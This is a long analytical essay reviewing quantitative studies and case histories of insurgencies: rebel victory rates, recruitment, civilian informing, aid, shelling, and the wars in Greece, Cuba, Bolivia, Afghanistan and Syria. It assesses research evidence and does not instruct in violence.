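The rate may have fallen since. The Uppsala programme counted more than 50 active state-based conflicts in every year from 2021 to 2024, and 61 in 2024. In those four years, rebels overthrew a national government after a long war twice, in Afghanistan and Syria, which is a rate of a little under 1% per conflict per year. But two events are too few to establish a decline, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3%. The comparison is also rough, because the recent rate is per conflict and the older one is per group.

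There is better evidence that clear victories by either side have become less common. Joakim Kreutz, whose categories Cunningham and colleagues adapted, found that after the Cold War fewer conflicts ended with one side winning and more ended in agreements, ceasefires or a gradual decline in fighting. A low rate of rebel victory therefore doesn't mean that governments are winning more often.

### Where the regressions and the counts disagree

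Rebels do worse in the group-level data than in RAND's 89 wars, but how much worse depends on which endings the total includes. The right-hand column uses the 288 endings in *It Takes Two*, which exclude coups and colonial wars.

| Rebel victories as a share of | RAND (2006 data) | *It Takes Two* |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wins for either side | 48% | 43% |
| Clear wins plus mixed outcomes or formal agreements | 36% | 26% |
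| All of these plus wars that faded (RAND also includes ongoing wars) | 29% | 16% |

The first row is similar in both. The others differ partly because *It Takes Two* counts each rebel group separately. Chad's civil war involved 13 pairings of government and rebels, and the rebel groups could not all take power. The lower death threshold also brings in weaker groups, and leaving out colonial wars removes conflicts that rebels nearly always won.

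Fights that faded are the largest category in *It Takes Two*, with 111 of the 288 endings. Earlier researchers agreed that civil wars usually end in victory rather than settlement. *Civil War Termination* (2013) mentions a much-cited estimate that two-thirds of civil wars ended in victory, while two-thirds of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement. Victories still outnumber agreements in the group-level data, by 108 to 69, but they make up only 38% of endings when faded fights are included.

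The regressions mostly support RAND's finding on sponsors. Lyall and Wilson found that governments were more likely to lose when insurgents had outside support, even after controlling for mechanisation, occupation and other factors. Sponsored groups' other advantages are therefore less likely to fully explain RAND's ratio of two wins per loss, though sponsors may still have chosen groups that were already likely to win.

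The findings on sanctuary disagree more sharply. In RAND's data, insurgents with a willing foreign host won 63% of their decided wars, while Carter found that such hosts made terrorist groups more likely to be destroyed. Size may explain much of this difference. A host that shelters thousands of fighters may not be able to hand them over even if it wants to, but it can easily give up a cell of thirty. RAND's cases would also leave out most groups betrayed in their first year. Carter's result is probably the better guide for a small group.

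RAND also suspected that internal sanctuary could be as valuable as voluntary sanctuary. The results on rebel-held territory support this for how long a group lasts, but count against it for whether the group wins. They are not a perfect test, because a group can hide in a forest or a slum without controlling it.

The findings conflict most directly on which side benefits from a long war. RAND found that insurgents won 48% of decided wars overall, but only 30% of those that lasted more than 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the government's chance of winning declines as a war goes on. For a typical pairing of a government and a rebel group in their data, a government victory is the most likely outcome only for about the first 50 days, and after three years it is no more likely than a rebel victory or an agreement.

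Their estimates are less decisive than this sounds. Each time a war doubles in length, the odds that the government wins soon fall by 27%, and the odds that the rebels win soon fall by 20%. If the errors in these two estimates are independent, the difference between them is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The data do clearly show that every kind of ending becomes less likely as a war gets older.

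Much of the remaining disagreement could come from the first few weeks, when governments crush many groups. *It Takes Two* has a lower death threshold, so it includes some of these early government victories, while RAND leaves most of them out. These victories don't show that rebels grow stronger by surviving, since governments may simply beat the easiest opponents first.

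## Local evidence on recruits, informers and government violence

Countries at war differ in many ways that a regression can't control for, but neighbouring villages may be alike in nearly everything that matters. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance, or something close to it, decides what happens to similar places. If a drunken gun crew shells one village but misses another like it, a later difference in insurgent attacks probably comes from the shelling. The comparison would be much less reliable if the army had chosen which village to shell, because it probably expected to find insurgents there.

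Many of these studies compare changes in different places. Suppose that attacks fall from ten to six in a village that receives aid, and from ten to nine in a similar village that doesn't. The estimated effect of the aid is three fewer attacks, because attacks would have fallen by one anyway. This assumes that both villages would have followed the same trend without the aid, which is easier to believe over three months than over three years.

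### Why people join

*Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2008), the best-known evidence on recruits, surveyed people in Sierra Leone, where the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) rebelled in 1991. The sample included 1,043 former fighters and 184 people who had not fought. Nearly nine in ten of the RUF's former fighters said the group had abducted them. It also promised recruits money and jobs. Pro-government militias relied much more on volunteers, who often already had friends in the militia and wanted to protect their families.

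People who were poor, had little schooling or felt shut out of politics were more likely to join the rebels, but also more likely to join the militias fighting the rebels. Anger at the government can't explain why they joined the militias. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that such people may be easier for any armed group to recruit or manipulate.

The abduction figure may be too high, since a former rebel who wants to go home has a good reason to say he was forced to join. The survey also covers people who joined throughout a long war, and a new group usually has too few armed men to abduct anyone. The survey is therefore better evidence about how an established insurgency recruits than about how a new one finds its first members.

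World markets largely set crop prices, so changes in those prices provide a natural experiment on how wages affect violence. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) compared Colombian municipalities that grew a lot of coffee with those that grew little. The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Wages fell in the coffee areas and violence rose. The average coffee municipality had nearly a fifth more guerrilla attacks than it would otherwise have had. Colombia exports enough coffee to affect the world price, so Dube and Vargas used changes in exports from other large producers to isolate the part of the fall that came from abroad.

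They read this as evidence that people are more willing to fight when honest work pays less. Oil had the opposite effect. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the oil regions, probably because oil employs few people and gives armed groups more to steal. Whether prosperity reduces violence therefore depends on who receives the money.

The evidence on unemployment doesn't fit the wage explanation well. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Eli Berman, Michael Callen, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, 2011) found that places with more unemployment in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines did not have more attacks on the government and its allies, and if anything had fewer. This is only a correlation, and checkpoints and road closures could destroy jobs while also stopping attacks. The pattern could also mean that insurgents had all the recruits they needed, and that something else limited how often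 they attacked.

### When do civilians inform?

In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) propose that information is the limiting factor. Their model applies where some civilians know what the insurgents are doing and the government is strong enough to act on a tip. Lewis found that villagers' silence protects new rebel groups, and in this model it also matters to established ones.

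The model's three players are a government, a rebel group and a community. The government decides how much to spend on services (*g*) and how hard to hunt the rebels (*m*). At the same time, the rebels decide how much violence to attempt (*v*). The community then decides whether to inform. It prefers rebel rule to government rule by an amount *n*, which only the community knows.

If the government controls the area, the community gets the services but dislikes being ruled by the government, so its gain is g − n. If the rebels control it, the community gets no services and suffers from the fighting, so it loses *v*. It informs when g − n is greater than −v, which means that

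n < g + v

If *n* is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lowest value *L* and a highest value *U*, the government's chance of controlling the area is

p = h(m) × (g + v − L)/(U − L)

The fraction is the chance that the community informs, and h(m) is the chance that the government can use what it learns. If the government learns nothing, it has no chance of control, however strong its army is.

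Each extra attack hurts the community and so makes it more likely to inform on the rebels. The rebels have to weigh the damage they do against this risk and the cost of fighting. Services also make informing more likely, which makes an attack less worthwhile. The table illustrates this with invented numbers: *n* lies between 0 and 10, h(m) is 0.8, the damage from a successful attack equals *v*, and the rebels' cost of fighting is 0.06v².

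| Services (*g*) | Violence the rebels attempt (*v*) | Chance the community informs | Chance of government control | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 36% | 29% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 50% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 64% | 51% | 1.2 |

In this example, services reduce violence because the community would lose them under the rebels, not because they make anyone less willing to rebel. Berman and colleagues show that the prediction fails if people keep the services whoever is in control. The assumption that people would lose them has some support. Berman and colleagues report that 61% of 210 officers and officials running aid projects in Afghanistan said they would halt a project if local people began to support the insurgents more. The assumption is more plausible for a clinic that needs government staff than for a road.

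### The test in Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the model across Iraq's 104 districts. They compared American military records of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces between 2004 and 2008 with about $3.1 billion of spending on small local projects, most of which military commanders chose.

Berman and colleagues found that, within a district, each extra dollar spent on the projects per resident over six months was associated with about 1.1 fewer attacks per 100,000 people. They looked at changes within each district because commanders sent money to violent places. Without that adjustment, each extra dollar was associated with 2.1 more attacks per 100,000.

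The projects had no detectable effect from 2004 to 2006. In 2007 and 2008, when American troops moved out of large bases and into the neighbourhoods, each dollar was associated with 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 59 over the full period. The reduction per dollar was about six times as large for projects costing $50,000 or less as for bigger ones. Berman and colleagues think officers living among Iraqis knew better what people wanted, and small projects needed less approval from distant headquarters.

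Commanders still chose when and where to spend, so this is not a natural experiment. An officer might start small projects once he could see that a district was calming down, and the spending would then seem to have caused a decline in violence that was already under way. Berman and colleagues adjusted for each district's trend and for earlier changes in violence, but these figures don't include everything a commander knows about the coming month. More troops also arrived in 2007, and many Sunni fighters changed sides, both of which could have reduced violence.

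They calculate that $37 per person would have offset the average level of violence at the later rate. This figure shouldn't be taken as the price of peace, because average spending was under $11 per person and their model assumes that each further dollar of services has less effect than the one before.

### Aid that attracts attacks

Rebels in the model respond to services by fighting less, but they can't try to stop the services from arriving, as real insurgents can. In *Aid Under Fire* (2014), Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied a Philippine programme that offered development projects to the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province. Municipalities just inside and just outside the cut-off were much alike, except that only those inside could get the aid.

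Municipalities that barely qualified suffered considerably more conflict casualties than those that narrowly missed out. Insurgents started most of the additional fighting while officials and villagers were still preparing the projects. Crost and colleagues conclude that the insurgents wanted to sabotage a programme they expected to reduce their support. If so, the insurgents shared Berman and colleagues' view that aid works.

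The same researchers later studied a Philippine programme that gave cash to poor families, and found that conflict fell. This study had a stronger design because officials had assigned villages to the programme at random. Cash paid to households is harder to sabotage than a project that needs months of public meetings.

Results from Afghanistan are mixed too. *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* concludes that reconstruction there was ineffective. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov randomly assigned a development programme among 500 villages, and found that it improved attitudes to the government but did not reduce violence in districts near the Pakistani border. A possible reason, according to the information model, is that fighters who cross the border for a raid depend much less on villagers' silence than fighters who live among them.

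### Phones and tips

A mobile phone lets a civilian report an insurgent without walking into a police station. It also helps insurgents coordinate, set off bombs and keep track of their own members, as Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?* explains. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) tested which effect was larger in Iraq by following the spread of the phone network from 2004 to 2009. They found that insurgent violence fell where coverage increased.

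They credit information from civilians, but phones also let the army listen to insurgents. American forces found Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, partly through intercepted calls. A fall in attacks can't show how much was due to interception and how much to civilians' tips.

Shapiro and Siegel report in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to keep theirs running. The Iraqi insurgents may have misjudged their interests. Or each Iraqi group may have wanted phones for its own operations, even if phones did the insurgency as a whole more harm than good by enabling people to inform.

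The effect of phone coverage also seems to depend on whether the state can respond to calls. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found in 2013 that phone coverage in Africa was associated with more political violence. Police who can't reach a village gain little from a call, while rebels can use the phones right away.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) uses declassified records of tips Iraqis gave to Coalition forces. Iraqis gave fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents killed them. These results are the most direct support for the idea behind the information model, because the study measures informing itself instead of inferring it from the number of attacks.

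In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found that Afghans also gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed civilians. But an earlier Afghan survey by Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai found that people harmed by the Taliban did not become more supportive of the foreign forces, while people harmed by the foreign forces became more supportive of the Taliban. Both results can be true, since someone can report a bomb on his road to soldiers he doesn't support.

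### Does shelling villages work?

Most writers think indiscriminate government violence backfires, because victims want revenge and because joining the insurgents may be safer than staying at home. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) cites a review listing more than 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which this happened.

The evidence in those cases can be misleading, as his example from the German occupation of the Soviet Union shows. After German troops destroyed the village of Liakhovo, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. The partisans had split their existing bands in two because German violence had made large groups too dangerous, so the increase did not reflect a surge of recruits. Tens of thousands of local people did join them by 1944, when Germany was losing the war.

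Lyall looked for something closer to an experiment in Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatist and Islamist insurgents. Between 2000 and 2005, artillery at two Russian bases hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range. The base at Shali, which did 71% of the shelling, used "harassment and interdiction" fire, which under Russian doctrine was meant to come at random times and last for random durations. At the other base, Khankala, most of the shelling was accidental or the work of drunken soldiers.

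He paired each of 159 artillery strikes with a similar village that the Russians had not shelled, matching on features such as population, poverty, altitude and recent insurgent attacks. He then compared attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| Average insurgent attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
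| Similar villages not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51, or 24% of the earlier rate in the shelled villages. This estimate is quite uncertain, as Lyall's 95% confidence interval corresponds to a reduction of roughly 8% to 40%. Strikes that killed people did not provoke more attacks than strikes that only damaged buildings, and attacks did not rise in villages within five kilometres of those shelled.

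Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the insurgents for attracting the shells and pressed them to stop. His data can't confirm this, because they record attacks, not what people said or which side they joined. Harassment fire is also meant to make movement dangerous, so the insurgents may have attacked less because they couldn't travel safely, without anyone's loyalties changing.

The political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that the shelling was truly random. Lyall answers part of this objection by showing that none of the village features he measured predicted the shelling much better than a coin toss, and that matching made earlier attack rates almost identical in shelled and unshelled villages. But the gunners could still have chosen targets based on something he didn't measure.

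### Bombing in Vietnam and accidents in Iraq

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) found the opposite for American bombing in Vietnam. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score and rounded it to a whole number, so 3.49 became 3 and 3.51 became 4. The military used the rounded scores to help choose targets, so hamlets whose scores were just rounded down were much more likely to be bombed than nearly identical hamlets whose scores were just rounded up.

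Bombing strengthened the communist insurgency. Going from no bombing to the average amount made a hamlet about 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, in a sample where about 38% had one. Bombing also weakened local government and made people less active in non-communist civic groups.

This design is more convincing than Lyall's because the random variation comes from a known rounding rule, while Lyall had to infer randomness from doctrine, drunkenness and the similarity of the villages. But it provides less evidence about hamlets whose scores were far from a threshold, including Viet Cong strongholds that the Americans would have bombed anyway.

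Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The US Marines, on one side, put more effort into protecting and assisting villages, while the Army, on the other, relied on overwhelming firepower. The Army's side had more insurgent attacks, and people there had worse attitudes towards the United States. Dell and Querubin call it only "plausible" that the difference in strategy caused this, since other things may also have changed at the boundary.

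Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2010, published in 2012) tracks violence in Iraq by district from 2004 to early 2009. Insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians.

Condra and Shapiro rely on the fact that whether a firefight or a stray shell kills a bystander is partly luck. Killings by insurgents predict fewer attacks the next week. If the results only reflected heavy fighting, which kills civilians and predicts more attacks the next week, killings by insurgents should also predict more attacks. The effects lasted less than four weeks and were strongest in cities and in districts where Sunnis and Shias lived together. This fits a change in tips better than a change in recruits, because a man who joins to avenge his brother is unlikely to go home after a month.

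### What might reconcile them

Findings may disagree partly because governments use different amounts of violence. Zhukov (2023) argues that repression provokes resistance up to a threshold and suppresses it beyond that, and finds evidence for this in Chechnya and across countries. Past the threshold, the government destroys the opposition faster than it can recover, and civilians decide that supporting the rebels is too dangerous.

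The amount of firepower can't be all that matters, since American bombing in Vietnam was far heavier than the shelling in Lyall's study, whose 159 strikes killed at least 265 people. Zhukov's threshold depends on how fast the opposition can replace its losses. North Vietnam backed the Viet Cong, while the Chechen insurgents had no comparable sponsor and had shrunk from 10,000 or more fighters to between 500 and 750 by 2005. The same level of violence could therefore be past the threshold in one war and well short of it in another. Because a government can't see the threshold in advance, a general whose brutality has failed can always claim that more would have worked.

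Civilians' options may also matter. Lyall expects that weak insurgents who depend on local people will give way when villagers ask them to stop. In Iraq, civilians angry with the insurgents could report them to a strong army, and civilians angry with the Coalition could stop reporting. Vietnamese peasants whose hamlets the Americans had bombed could ask the Viet Cong to leave, but the Viet Cong had less need to listen.

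None of the three studies counted recruits, so they can't give the number of recruits per civilian casualty used in Kress and Szechtman's equations. The shelling study suggests that this number could be small or even negative over 90 days in Chechnya. The rise in guerrilla squads suggests that it was positive in Vietnam, but a squad can also appear in a hamlet because fighters arrived from elsewhere.

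### From villages to wars

A local comparison can also miss effects that reach every village. Suppose 100 villages have two attacks each, and the army shells half of them. Shelling prevents 0.5 attacks in each shelled village, but news of it angers people across the region and adds 0.6 attacks per village, shelled or not. Shelled villages then have 2.1 attacks each and the others have 2.6. The comparison correctly shows fewer attacks where shells fell, but the total has risen from 200 to 235.

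In Chechnya, attacks fell slightly in the villages that weren't shelled, which is evidence against shelling having greatly increased violence there. But insurgent violence was declining across Chechnya in those years, so the shelling could have slowed the decline without anyone noticing. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of the war from his 90-day result. He also points out that the Russians never tried to win people over, so the study can't show whether that would have reduced attacks more than shelling did.

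A low number of attacks in a district may mean that the government has driven the insurgents out, or that the insurgents control it and have nobody left there to attack. Dell and Querubin avoid this ambiguity by also measuring guerrilla squads and local government, but most of the work on Iraq relies on attacks. Attacks there fell steeply after 2007, but in 2014 the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities.

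Dell and Querubin say that their estimates don't show whether the United States would have done better to stay out of Vietnam. Their comparisons also can't measure what a sponsor or a foreign sanctuary contributed, because the men and weapons that North Vietnam sent south helped the insurgents in hamlets on both sides of every rounding threshold.

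## Case histories in which one condition changed

When Yugoslavia closed its border to Greece's communist guerrillas in 1949, they all lost the same sanctuary at once, so no comparison of villages could measure the effect. A case history follows a single war through a change like this. The historian dates the change, checks whether the insurgents were already in decline, and looks for the steps that should connect the change to the decline. If the closed border ruined the guerrillas by cutting off their ammunition, they should have run short only after it closed.

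When a border closes during a rebellion, a case history can't show what would have happened if it had stayed open. Several conditions usually change around the same time, and a historian who knows how the war ended can easily find early signs of that ending. We also can't learn from one war how often other rebellions survive a border closure.

### Greece, 1945–1949

The Greek state looked easy to overthrow in 1946. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Guerrilla War Communists Lost* (1963), war and occupation had wrecked the economy, the non-communist parties were feuding over the monarchy, and communists had infiltrated the civil service and the army. The army also had no experience fighting guerrillas.

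The Communist Party's force, the Democratic Army of Greece, had sanctuary in Yugoslavia and Albania, which also gave it weapons and training. Most of its supplies came through Yugoslavia. The guerrillas did well at first with hit-and-run attacks, and their numbers grew until mid-1948.

In late 1947 the communist guerrillas began trying to hold ground in the mountains inside Greece. History Today's *The Greek Civil War Ends* says their commander, Markos Vafiadis, was urged by his political commissars to seize towns near the northern border as the seat of a communist government. He tried, but could not keep them. Origins' *Greek Civil War, 1946-1949* (2016) calls the change of tactics a fatal mistake because the guerrillas had too few men for conventional war. By 1949 they had about 20,000 light infantry against an army of nearly 200,000. Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered ten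 to one in open battle needs fighters each 100 times as effective as the enemy's to match it.

But the mistake took a long time to prove fatal, and the guerrillas survived more than a year of conventional fighting while they could still retreat into Yugoslavia. Throughout 1948 the army attacked their mountain bases and sometimes drove them out, but each time they crossed the border, regrouped and came back. The army was still struggling at the end of that year, although it had nearly doubled in size since 1946 and had substantial American help.

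The army improved in early 1949 under a new commander and won several engagements by the spring. By early summer the guerrillas were on the defensive, though they still had large militia reserves. The Yugoslav leader, Josip Broz Tito, closed the border in July. The army attacked the mountain bases again in August, the surviving guerrillas retreated into Albania, and the war was over by the end of the year.

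The guerrillas' decline began before July, so the closure can't have started it. Its main effect was probably to make defeats permanent. In 1948 beaten units recovered in Yugoslavia and returned, but after July 1949 they could not. The comparison is imperfect because the army they faced had also improved since 1948. RAND concludes that the loss of Yugoslavia was essential to the collapse, whatever the relative importance of the change of tactics and the improved army. That seems a little too strong, since an army with ten times as many soldiers might have won anyway, though probably more slowly.

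It is also unclear when the guerrillas lost Yugoslav help. RAND dates the break to July 1949, but History Today says the aid stopped because the Greek party sided with Moscow in the 1948 split between Tito and Stalin. If supplies were already falling months before the border closed, some of the army's success in early 1949 may have come from the guerrillas' shortages, and Yugoslavia mattered more than the July date suggests. Whichever date is right, Tito's reasons for ending the aid had little to do with how the guerrillas were fighting, so Greece is better evidence than most cases of how losing a sponsor affects an insurgency.

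### Cuba, 1956–1959

Castro landed in eastern Cuba in December 1956 with 81 companions, and within days the army had killed, captured or scattered most of them. About 20 regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains. Local peasants fed and guided them, and an underground organisation in the cities sent recruits, money and weapons.

In the summer of 1958 President Fulgencio Batista's army tried to drive Castro's rebels out of the mountains. About 300 full-time rebel fighters faced perhaps 10,000 of the army's 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers. The real ratio is uncertain, since RAND warns against assuming that either side kept or provided accurate figures. The offensive had failed by August. The rebels then came down from the mountains and took towns while more and more soldiers refused to fight, and Batista fled on New Year's Eve.

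The United States, Batista's main foreign backer, stopped sending him arms in March 1958 and told him in December that it no longer supported him. The embargo came before the summer offensive, but his army outnumbered the rebels by about 100 to one and can hardly have failed for lack of rifles. The embargo may have done more damage by persuading officers that Batista had no future. The December message came months after the offensive had failed, so it can only help explain how quickly the government fell. American officials doubted Batista partly because his repression had made him unpopular, and that unpopularity would have hurt him even if the arms had kept coming.

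### Guevara's theory and his death in Bolivia

In *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960), Guevara concluded from the Cuban Revolution that irregular forces can defeat an army, that revolutionaries don't have to wait for the right conditions because an armed band can create them, and that in Latin America the fighting should take place mainly in the countryside. The French writer Régis Debray later developed this into the theory of the *foco*, which holds that successful attacks show peasants that the state is vulnerable, the state's reprisals turn them against it, and recruits begin to arrive.

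Guevara also warned in the book that an uprising could not succeed against a government that had come to power through a vote, even a fraudulent one, and that kept up an appearance of legality, because people would still hope for peaceful change.

Bolivia had such a government when Guevara arrived in late 1966. René Barrientos had won a presidential election that year and was popular with many peasants, who had received land after the 1952 revolution. Guevara led about 50 fighters, including experienced Cubans, into the thinly populated south-east. The Bolivian Communist Party refused to back him after a quarrel over who would command, which left him with little support in the cities. His men studied Quechua, but the local people who didn't speak Spanish mostly spoke Guaraní.

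No local peasants joined Guevara's band in Bolivia. He complained in his diary for September 1967 that they gave no help and were turning into informers. A few weeks earlier, a farmer had led part of the band to a river crossing where soldiers were waiting. In October a battalion trained by American special forces captured Guevara, and a Bolivian soldier shot him the next day.

Guevara's band was more than twice the size of the one that regrouped under Castro in the Sierra Maestra, its leaders had far more experience, and it also hid in rough country, so numbers, skill and terrain don't explain why it failed. The clearest difference is that the people around Castro's band helped it and kept quiet, while those around Guevara's informed on it. This fits Lewis's finding in Uganda that new groups survive when villagers don't report them.

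The two cases also differed in other ways. Washington was cutting its ties with Batista but training Barrientos's soldiers. Guevara's later start was also a disadvantage in itself, because governments across Latin America had seen what happened in Cuba and were watching for small bands in the mountains.

Cuba was also weaker evidence for Guevara's theory than he thought. The mountain band drew its support from an existing urban movement against Batista, rather than creating it from nothing. Guevara had fought in the mountains and gave the city organisers too little credit. Castro's victory also depended on luck, because the guerrilla campaign would have ended in December 1956 if the army had caught another 20 men.

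### RAND's odds for the Taliban

The Taliban ruled most of Afghanistan until American and allied Afghan forces drove them out in 2001. The survivors retreated to Quetta and the tribal areas of Pakistan, and by 2006 they had recovered enough to seize districts in southern Afghanistan. In 2010 RAND compared their position with the wars that had been decided among the 89 insurgencies it studied. The table converts RAND's odds into percentages.

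| Condition | Odds in the Taliban's favour | Equivalent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sanctuary in Pakistan | 2:1 | 67% |
| Outside support for the Taliban | slightly above 1:1 | just over 50% |
| Direct foreign support for the government | 5:4 | 56% |
| Selective use of terrorism | 14:8 | 64% |
| A government that is democratic only in name | 6:1 | 86% |
| Low income | more than 2:1 | more than 67% |
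| Low urbanisation | more than 2:1 | more than 67% |

The first figure is rounded up from 63%, but every condition in the table favoured the Taliban. Ben Connable, the study's lead author, said the study could not be predictive, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Precedent suggests Afghanistan Taliban could win*. He also thought much of the American military plan resembled methods that had worked elsewhere.

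A second RAND method gave a more hopeful result. In *Counterinsurgency Scorecard Update* (2016), experts scored Afghanistan in 2015 on the 26 good and bad practices from RAND's later study. The total was +2, which equaled the lowest score of any past winner but still put the government within the winning range. The update nevertheless concluded that a negotiated settlement was the most promising way to end the war.

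The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. The 2010 odds favored the eventual winner and the 2015 score did not, but one war is a weak test of either. Forecasts that give one side a 67% chance should be wrong about a third of the time. The score was also based on conditions in Afghanistan in 2015, and much had changed by 2021.

RAND expected that losing its sanctuary in Pakistan would badly weaken the Taliban, which rested there in winter and used it for supplies and recruits. The Taliban never lost it, so this was never tested. In 2018 CSIS's *The Insurgent Sanctuary in Pakistan* reported that Taliban leaders still had sanctuary there and support from Pakistan's security agencies. An earlier RAND study had noted that every successful Afghan insurgency since 1979 had a safe haven in a neighbouring country. This would be stronger evidence if the study had also counted the unsuccessful insurgencies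 that had one.

The Taliban had sanctuary in Pakistan for nearly 20 years before they won. The sanctuary probably explains how they survived their defeat in 2001, but it can't explain why they won in 2021 and not in 2011. The big change just before their victory was that the government lost most of its American military support. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, and by the summer of 2021 most of its troops had gone, along with the contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and Kabul fell nine days later. Many garrisons made deals or surrendered with little fighting.

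This shows a problem with using RAND's odds to predict the effect of a change. The odds compare different governments, so they don't measure what happens when a government that has come to depend on foreign troops loses them. RAND's 5:4 odds counted direct foreign support for the government as a small advantage for the Taliban. Taken literally, that implies the American withdrawal should have slightly helped Kabul. RAND's discussion of individual wars was a better guide here, because in it RAND warned that a badly timed withdrawal very often leads to defeat or a mixed settlement.

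### Syria: what happened in Idlib

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, began in 2012 as the Syrian branch of the Islamic State of Iraq. It switched its allegiance to al-Qaeda in 2013, broke with it in 2016 and took its present name in 2017. By then it was one of the strongest groups in Idlib, a north-western province bordering Turkey.

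Idlib was one of four areas that Russia, Iran and Turkey named as "de-escalation zones" in 2017. Assad's government retook the other three in 2018. In May 2020, Crisis Group's *Silencing the Guns in Syria's Idlib* called Idlib "the rebellion's last stronghold". The zones are useful to compare because all four faced the same government in the same war.

Idlib had Turkey's protection. HTS let Turkish soldiers into the province in late 2017, according to ECFR's *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (Syria)*. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, reports that Turkey became Idlib's protector under a 2018 agreement with Russia, and that its military intervention in 2020 stopped Assad from retaking the province. Turkey classed HTS as a terrorist organisation but protected Idlib to prevent another wave of refugees. Idlib also took in many fighters who had left the other three zones, so Turkish protection may not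 be the only reason it survived.

A ceasefire in March 2020 gave HTS more than four years to prepare. Zelin (2024), in *The Patient Efforts Behind Hayat Tahrir al-Sham’s Success in Aleppo*, describes what it did with them:

- It strengthened the civilian government it had backed since 2017, which ran ministries, courts and an emergency committee.
- It opened a military college in December 2021, so that fighters from many rival factions would learn to work together.
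- It developed drones for surveillance and attack.
- It set up a centre in December 2023 to encourage Assad's soldiers to defect.

HTS had already beaten its main rivals in Idlib. ECFR says HTS left some weakened factions in place because they could pass on Turkish support. New Lines Magazine's *Inside the Battle for Aleppo* reports that from mid-2020 HTS also moderated its rhetoric and sought alliances with former enemies, although some members left and accused its leaders of treason.

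The offensive began on 27 November 2024. According to a timeline by the London institute IISS (2025), the rebels took Aleppo on 29 November, Hama on 5 December, Homs on 7 December and Damascus on 8 December. CTC Sentinel (2026) lists four other main groups in the coalition, as well as foreign fighters. Drones dropped leaflets telling soldiers how to defect, and bakeries in Idlib sent 100,000 loaves to Aleppo. EUAA's *Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) and allied groups* notes that the rebels also captured weapons depots and armoured vehicles along the way.

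### How much did Assad's sponsors matter?

Russia and Iran had saved Assad before but did not in 2024. SWP attributes this mainly to other wars. Russia was concentrating on Ukraine. Israeli strikes had pushed Iran to withdraw key personnel from Syria, and a war with Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Iraqi militias stayed out because they feared American and Israeli retaliation. Iranian commanders also said they could not fight for Assad's demoralised troops.

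Giustozzi, in *Russia and the Collapse of the Assad Regime*, puts more weight on a quarrel between Assad and Moscow. Russia had built up its own network of Syrian officers, and Assad saw it as a threat. Russia made its heaviest cuts in late 2023 and early 2024, nearly two years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine but around the time Assad removed Suhail al-Hasan, a commander close to Moscow. By 2024 Russian funding was 70% below its peak of about $2.5 billion a year, which implies roughly $750 million a year. The number of Russian advisers had fallen from 671 in 2017 to about 80.

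Giustozzi also describes how the cuts affected the army. Soldiers' pay fell behind inflation or came late, officers took second jobs, and some sold their men semi-permanent leave. The army still had about 100,000 active fighters in August 2024, but many units' commanders were absent when the offensive began.

His evidence comes from 30 interviews, 24 of them with Syrian soldiers and officials, who had reasons to blame Russia for their own failures. But local researchers conducted the interviews for him between 2016 and 2024, and several of the warnings he quotes predate the collapse, so they can't have been made in hindsight. Money doesn't fully explain the collapse either. SWP says that the army's Fifth Corps, which had strong Russian support, was among the forces that resisted little or quickly collapsed.

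Zelin thinks that HTS took Aleppo partly because Assad and his allies were weak, but that it could not have done so without its years of preparation. He published this on 3 December, five days before Damascus fell, so knowledge of the final victory could not have shaped his view. Many later accounts do suffer from hindsight. Syria in Transition complains of "a rush of we-told-you-so publications" and is sceptical of Patrick Haenni and Jerome Drevon's thesis that Idlib's population pushed HTS towards moderation. Their book on the subject, *Transformed by the People* (Hurst, 2025), draws partly on interviews with HTS leaders, and people who have won a war tend to remember their plans as better than they were.

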